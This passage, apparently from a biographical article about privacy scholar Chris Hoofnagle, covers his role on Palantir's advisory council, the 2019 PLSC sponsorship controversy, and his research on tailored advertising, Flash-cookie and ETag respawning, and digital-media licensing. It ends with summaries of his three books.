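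Palantir announced the council in 2012. The Intercept's *How Peter Thiel's Palantir Helped the NSA Spy on the Whole World* (2017) quotes the company's description of it as "advisory only", with Palantir making all decisions. Members sign a nondisclosure agreement. Palantir said they could discuss anything it had not marked as confidential, and that it rarely marked anything. When The Intercept asked current and former members about the company's work for spy agencies, all but one either did not reply or declined to comment, citing the agreement. The exception was Omer Tene, a former member, who said the council heard about new products and client engagements and advised on how to reduce the risks to privacy and civil liberties. He would not say whether intelligence work had caused tension. The Intercept did not identify the others, so the article does not show whether Hoofnagle was contacted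 or how he responded.

In a 2022 leaflet, Palantir called the council "an independent advisory body". The members have their own careers, but the company decides what to show them, whether to take their advice and what they must keep secret. Outsiders therefore have little way to tell whether the council has ever changed anything.

The criticism of Hoofnagle came in 2019 through PLSC, which Palantir had sponsored since 2011. Shortly before that year's meeting in Berkeley, academics signed a letter asking the organizers to drop the company because Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used its software to find and deport immigrants. The Latino advocacy group Mijente published the letter in *Scholars Tell UC Berkeley Cut Ties with Palantir* (2019). The signers accepted that PLSC's policy kept sponsors from influencing the program, but they objected that sponsoring a leading privacy conference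 helped Palantir "polish its image".

The organizers at first refused. Marisa Franco, a co-founder of Mijente, then wrote *Palantir has no place at Berkeley* (2019), an opinion piece in The Guardian. She pointed out that Hoofnagle and Solove both sat on Palantir's privacy advisory board and called them "hardly independent" in deciding whether to keep its money. She also cited government documents showing that agents had used Palantir's software to investigate relatives of children who had crossed the border alone, and wrote that at least 443 people had been arrested in this way. By her account, the organizers had defended engaging with the company and implied that its funding kept fees low.

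Within days, PLSC dropped Palantir. Hoofnagle told Bloomberg that attendees had voiced serious opposition to the company. He said the protest outside had played no part in the decision, and that the protesters had declined his invitation to attend. In *How Palantir shifted course to play key role in ICE deportations* (2025), the pseudonymous privacy blogger Dissent, who signed the letter, credits the protest and says the conference took no Palantir money in later years. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because some of the critics were PLSC regulars. Kendra Albert of Harvard and Laura Moy of Georgetown, for instance, had attended in 2018 and signed the letter in 2019.

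Franco was right that there was a conflict of interest. People who advise a company are poorly placed to judge whether their conference should take its money, even if they judge honestly. The organizers did change their minds, which counts against the stronger suspicion that the advisory role would decide the matter, but they did so only after open opposition. The evidence on sponsors' influence is also mixed. At least six Palantir employees attended in 2018, and one of them, Kevin Meurer, had co-written one of the program's 78 papers, on the oversight of data-driven policing tools. That does not show that Palantir shaped the program, but its presence there went beyond a logo.

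Hoofnagle does not appear to have explained publicly why he advises Palantir. His comments to Bloomberg dealt only with the sponsorship. Any claim that he changed his views after EPIC, or that he joined the council to restrain the company, would be a guess.

The dispute over Palantir's immigration work has since grown. Dissent quotes a late 2025 Washington Post report that Palantir's software was helping ICE track undocumented immigrants and deport them faster. In a March 2026 letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Palantir (2026) denied building a master database from federal records. It said its ICE tool finds likely addresses for specific people, such as those with final removal orders, and that its platforms log every interaction. In the letter, Palantir describes at length how it assesses risks to human rights but never mentions the advisory council.

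Some safeguards that Palantir advertises resemble what Hoofnagle wanted from data brokers in 2005. He complained that ChoicePoint's customers just clicked through a statement of purpose and that the company could not see police searches, and he asked Congress to require audit logs. Palantir's software can make users justify sensitive actions, such as exporting personal data, and lets administrators review the reasons almost immediately. But those administrators may work for the same agency as the person searching, so the check depends on the agency's willingness to police itself. Hoofnagle and Solove's Model Regime also limited what the government could obtain from companies, whereas audit logs don't address whether an agency should have the data it searches.

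## Research and books

At Berkeley, Hoofnagle began to collect evidence on how much privacy people want, a question his 2005 report had left open. He and his co-authors asked people what they wanted and what they thought the law was, and examined how websites tracked their visitors.

### The 2009 survey on tailored advertising

Advertisers defended online tracking by saying that Americans wanted ads relevant to their interests. Hoofnagle tested this claim with Joseph Turow, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, and three others. For *Americans Reject Tailored Advertising and Three Activities That Enable It* (Turow, King and colleagues, 2009), a polling firm called 1,000 adult internet users across the continental United States on landlines and cell phones in June and July 2009. The margin of error was 3.6 percentage points, and the response rate was about 20%, typical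 for such polls.

Interviewers first asked whether people wanted websites to show them ads tailored to their interests, and 66% said no. They then told those who had said yes about three ways of gathering the necessary data, and asked whether each was acceptable. They repeated the questions for discounts and news. The last three columns of the table show the total of those who refused at the start and those who changed their minds.

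| Tailored content | Refused at the start | Refused if based on the site they were visiting | Refused if based on other sites | Refused if based on offline behavior, such as in stores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ads | 66% | 73% | 84% | 86% |
| Discounts | 49% | 62% | 78% | 78% |
| News | 57% | 71% | 83% | 85% |

These figures could only rise, because people who first said no were never asked whether tailoring based on a single site would be fine. The first column is therefore the safest measure of opposition to tailoring itself, and it shows that people were evenly divided on tailored discounts. The increases show that many people who liked tailored content disliked the tracking behind it.

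The survey also tested the claim, made by Disney head Robert Iger at a conference that summer, that young people don't care about privacy. Among people aged 18 to 24, 55% said no to tailored ads, compared with 82% of those over 65. When the question included tracking across other websites, 86% of the youngest group said no.

Answers to such questions depend heavily on their wording. When interviewers asked about letting advertisers "follow you online in an anonymous way in exchange for free content", 87% said they would probably or definitely not allow it. But in a survey by TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, 57% agreed that they were comfortable with advertisers using their browsing history if nobody could tie it to their name. Turow and colleagues objected that TRUSTe's respondents had volunteered online and might worry less about their data than other people.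 That may explain part of the gap, but "follow you" also sounds more sinister than "browsing history".

The results on legal knowledge are harder to dispute, because the questions had correct answers. On average, people correctly answered 1.5 of five true-or-false questions about online privacy law. For instance, 62% believed that a website with a privacy policy could not share their information without permission, and only 22% knew that this was false.

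### Cookies that came back

In summer 2009, Hoofnagle worked with Ashkan Soltani, from Berkeley's School of Information, and three visiting undergraduates to find out whether people could avoid tracking by deleting their cookies. For *Flash Cookies and Privacy* (Soltani, Canty and colleagues, 2009), they visited the 100 most popular US websites, browsed about ten pages on each, and recorded what the sites stored on the computer.

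They were looking for files left by Adobe Flash, the program that most browsers then used to play video. These "Flash cookies" had no expiration date by default, and every browser on the computer could use them. Because Flash kept them outside the browser, clearing the browser's cookies and history did not remove them. A company could therefore use one as a backup for an ordinary cookie. The researchers watched this happen on AOL.com:

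1. On the first visit, an outside company called ClearSpring stored the same identifying number in an ordinary cookie and a Flash cookie.
2. The researcher deleted the ordinary cookies and emptied the browser's cache, its store of saved files. The Flash cookie stayed.
3. On the next visit, a new ordinary cookie appeared with the old number, copied from the Flash cookie.
4. ClearSpring could now connect the new visit with the earlier ones, as if the user had deleted nothing.

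The researchers called this "respawning", a gaming term for coming back to life. They found Flash cookies on 54 of the 100 sites but named only six where respawning occurred. Many Flash cookies were harmless, and the most common type stored a video player's volume setting. Only four of the 100 sites mentioned Flash tracking in their privacy policies.

In one test, the researchers used the Network Advertising Initiative's opt-out, which Hoofnagle had criticized in 2005, to opt out of tracking by QuantCast, a member company. After they deleted their cookies, the tracking cookie came back without the opt-out.

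In 2011 Hoofnagle, Soltani and Nathan Good supervised two other undergraduates who repeated the study. *Behavioral Advertising* (Hoofnagle, Soltani and colleagues, 2012) describes the results for lawyers and policymakers.

| On the top 100 websites | July 2009 | July 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites that set ordinary cookies | 98 | 100 |
| Ordinary cookies | 3,602 | 5,675 |
| Sites that set Flash cookies | 54 | 37 |
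| Flash cookies | 281 | 100 |

Third parties, mostly tracking companies, had set 4,915 of the ordinary cookies in 2011. Google had cookies on 97 of the 100 sites.

Flash cookies had become less common, but the team found a new kind of respawning on Hulu, a video site. It used ETags, labels that help a browser avoid downloading the same file twice. A website sends a file with a label, and the browser saves both. On the next visit, the browser sends the label back to check whether the file has changed. Soltani's technical follow-up, *Flash Cookies and Privacy II* (2011), showed that KISSmetrics, which measured Hulu's audience, gave each visitor a different label that matched the number in their cookie. The label identified the user every time the browser checked the file, even in private browsing mode with all cookies blocked. To avoid being recognized across sites, a person would also have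 had to clear the cache after visiting each one.

The studies' effects are easier to trace than those of Hoofnagle's court briefs. QuantCast executives contacted him and Soltani almost immediately after the first paper and changed their service to stop the respawning. Internet users sued QuantCast, Clearspring, Hulu and others, and in the settlement QuantCast and Clearspring promised not to respawn cookies with Flash. The promise did not bind Hulu, which by 2011 was respawning cookies with its own code. Hulu and KISSmetrics stopped on July 29, 2011, the date of the second paper.

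Hoofnagle and colleagues used the findings to answer the charge that privacy rules paternalistically replace people's choices with a regulator's. They argued that it was advertisers who overrode people's choices. They compared the web to telemarketing. Telemarketers had found ways around the devices people bought to block their calls, and the Do-Not-Call Registry then let people refuse calls in a way that telemarketers had to respect.

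The comparison works well for respawning, because the company reverses the choice a person made by deleting a cookie. A rule against reversing such choices would be hard to call paternalistic. But the 2012 article also claims that advertisers were "making it impossible to avoid online tracking", and the evidence for that is weaker. Soltani could confirm the ETag method on only 31 of the 10,000 most popular websites. Most tracking still used ordinary cookies, which people could block or delete.

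### What people think they buy

Hoofnagle later worked with Aaron Perzanowski, a law professor then at Case Western Reserve University, to study another kind of unread terms, those for e-books, music and films sold online. Stores sell these with a "Buy Now" button, but their terms usually give the customer only a license, a limited permission to use the file. In 2009, for instance, Amazon remotely deleted copies of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from customers' Kindles.

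For *What We Buy When We Buy Now* (2017), Perzanowski and Hoofnagle built an imitation online store called MediaShop and showed it to 1,299 people who had paid for digital media in the past year or planned to in the next. Each person picked a title and saw one of four versions of its product page. Of the 970 people who saw a digital product, 14 opened the terms of use.

Of the people who saw a digital product with the usual button, 83% believed they would own it and 86% believed they could keep it as long as they liked. More than 40% thought they could lend it or give it away, nearly 30% thought they could leave it in a will, and 16% thought they could resell it. The license ruled out all of these.

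Perzanowski and Hoofnagle tried two remedies. They showed one group a "License Now" button and another a short list on the product page of what buyers could and could not do. They then scored everyone on seven questions about their rights.

| Product page | People | Average score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital product, "Buy Now" | 333 | 2.45 |
| Digital product, "License Now" | 310 | 2.27 |
| Digital product, short list of rights | 327 | 3.0 |
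| Physical product, "Buy Now" | 329 | 4.7 |

"License Now" reduced the share of people who thought they would own an e-book from 86% to 50%, but it did not help them understand what they could do with the e-book. The list helped more, though it did little for films, and people who saw it still got fewer than half the answers right. The scoring was also strict, since "No" was the correct answer to whether buyers could keep a digital product indefinitely. The seller reserved the power to take the product away, although in practice most buyers do keep their e-books.

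To show that these mistakes mattered, Perzanowski and Hoofnagle asked people what they would pay for the missing rights. Just over half said they would pay extra to lend, resell or use the product on any device. The average was $9.60, but the median was only $1, because a minority gave much higher answers. The amounts were also hypothetical, since no one spent real money.

Manne and Turkewitz (2017), in *Understanding ownership and property in the Digital Age*, complained that the article never asks what it means to "own" something. Perzanowski, in *Truthiness on the Market*, called the critique "laughably inaccurate". The complaint is partly valid for the 83% figure, since people may mean different things by owning a file, but the article acknowledges this. It treats the answer as a general impression and relies on separate, much less ambiguous questions about lending, reselling and so on.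 A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend recent work, called the short list a "sensible and inexpensive solution".

California has since addressed the same problem with AB 2426, which became law in September 2024, according to CalMatters' *AB 2426* (2024), and took effect on January 1, 2025. Cooley's *New California Law Requires Disclosures for Selling Online Digital Goods* (2024) explains that sellers must disclose conspicuously that the customer is buying a license and provide its terms separately. There is no good evidence that the MediaShop study led to the law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 2426* (2024), cites a 2016 Commerce Department report on the same confusion and does not mention the study.

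The study does suggest a weakness in the law. Under the version the committee analyzed, a seller could comply by stating that the purchase was a license and linking to the full terms. In the study, the similar "License Now" button did not improve people's knowledge of their rights, and 1.4% of the MediaShop shoppers opened a similar link.

Hoofnagle and Perzanowski extended the argument to devices in "The Tethered Economy" (2019), written with Aniket Kesari. Smart speakers and kitchen appliances depend on their makers' servers after the sale, so a maker can remove features or disable the product. The article acknowledges that this connection can also make products safer and add functions over time. It considers remedies in contract, tort, antitrust and consumer protection law, and concludes that none would be enough alone.

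### The gap between words and behavior

In 2005, Eric Goldman objected that people say they want privacy and then trade it away. His objection also applies to these surveys. If behavior is a better guide than what people say, surveys like the one from 2009 exaggerate how much people care about privacy.

Hoofnagle and Jennifer Urban, a Berkeley law professor, replied in "Alan Westin's Privacy Homo Economicus" (2014). Westin was a pioneer of privacy research whose polls divided Americans into three groups. "Fundamentalists" distrusted companies with their data, the "unconcerned" trusted them, and "pragmatists", the largest group, supposedly weighed the benefits of each exchange against the risks. This view supported self-regulation, because pragmatists could read privacy policies and choose the companies they liked.

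Westin sorted people by their reactions to three general statements about control over data, business practices and existing protections. He classed anyone who fit neither of the other two groups as a pragmatist. Hoofnagle and Urban objected that mixed answers do not show that someone weighs benefits against drawbacks. In their own surveys, they also found that people often lacked the knowledge to do so. They wrote that internet users "falsely believe that privacy policies convey specific, legally enforceable rights".

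The 2009 survey gives this reply mixed support. Among people who thought that existing laws and business practices protected them reasonably well, 39% wanted tailored ads, compared with 24% of those who disagreed. This fits the idea that misplaced confidence makes people more accepting. But scores on the legal quiz had no statistical relationship with wanting tailored ads. If ignorance of the law were the main reason people accepted tracking, those who knew more should have refused more often.

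Another answer, from the cookie studies, is that some people do act on their preferences. In a separate analysis of 2009 survey data, Hoofnagle and others found that 39% of internet users said they often deleted all their cookies. Respawning could restore those cookies without their knowledge. It occurred on too few sites to explain most of the gap between what people say and what they do, but it shows why the fact that someone was tracked is poor evidence that they consented.

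Hoofnagle and Urban's argument is strongest as a criticism of what others infer from behavior, but it does not show that survey answers measure what people would give up for privacy. Stated preferences and willingness to pay differed in the MediaShop study, where 46% of people who strongly preferred media they could lend would not pay anything extra for that right. Some may have thought the normal price should already include it, as Perzanowski and Hoofnagle suggest, but others may have cared less than they said.

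### Three books

*Federal Trade Commission Privacy Law and Policy* (2016) is Hoofnagle's history of and guide to the agency he had spent years lobbying. The first part covers the FTC's origins in 1914, its powers and its procedures. The second covers its privacy work by subject, including websites, children, data security, unwanted marketing and financial records. Hoofnagle argues that this work grew out of the FTC's long campaign against false advertising. Congress gave the agency broad powers because it could not list every unfair practice in advance, so applying those powers to new technology continues an old approach.

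The book is more sympathetic to the FTC than his writing at EPIC. In 2005 he criticized the agency's reliance on self-regulation, but in 2016 he presented its flexibility as a strength, while still wanting it to do more. These positions are compatible because he had always wanted the FTC to use its powers. He also continued to value state law, and credited breach-notice laws with preventing harm as well as exposing it. In a passage that he and Perzanowski quote in their article, he wrote that such laws "create strong incentives to collect less trigger information", meaning the kinds of data whose loss a company must report.

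*Law and Policy for the Quantum Age* (2022), written with the computer scientist Simson Garfinkel, is free to read online. It first explains quantum sensing, computing and communication, which exploit the behavior of matter and light at very small scales, and then considers what governments should do about them. Hoofnagle and Garfinkel give more weight to sensors than to the main subject of public discussion, the danger that a large quantum computer could break the encryption that protects online data. Quantum sensors measure things like gravity and magnetic fields very precisely. They were closer to practical use, and armed forces and intelligence agencies could use them to find what an adversary wants to hide.

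The authors set out four possible futures rather than a single forecast:

- Governments lead the field and keep the most powerful technology for themselves.
- Governments and companies develop it openly, with wide benefits.
- Rival blocs led by the United States and China develop it separately.
- Progress disappoints and funding dries up, in what they call a "quantum winter".

*Cybersecurity in Context* (2024) is a textbook by Hoofnagle and Golden G. Richard III, a computer scientist who specializes in digital forensics. It is for readers who may know the law or the technology but not both. It first explains what cybersecurity means and how networks and attacks work, then covers economics, human behavior, and the role of the military and intelligence agencies. The legal chapters cover consumer protection, computer crime, critical infrastructure such as power grids, intellectual property,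 and the duties of private companies. The book treats security as a problem of incentives and institutions as well as faulty code. For example, a company may underspend on protecting data because its customers bear much of the cost of a breach.
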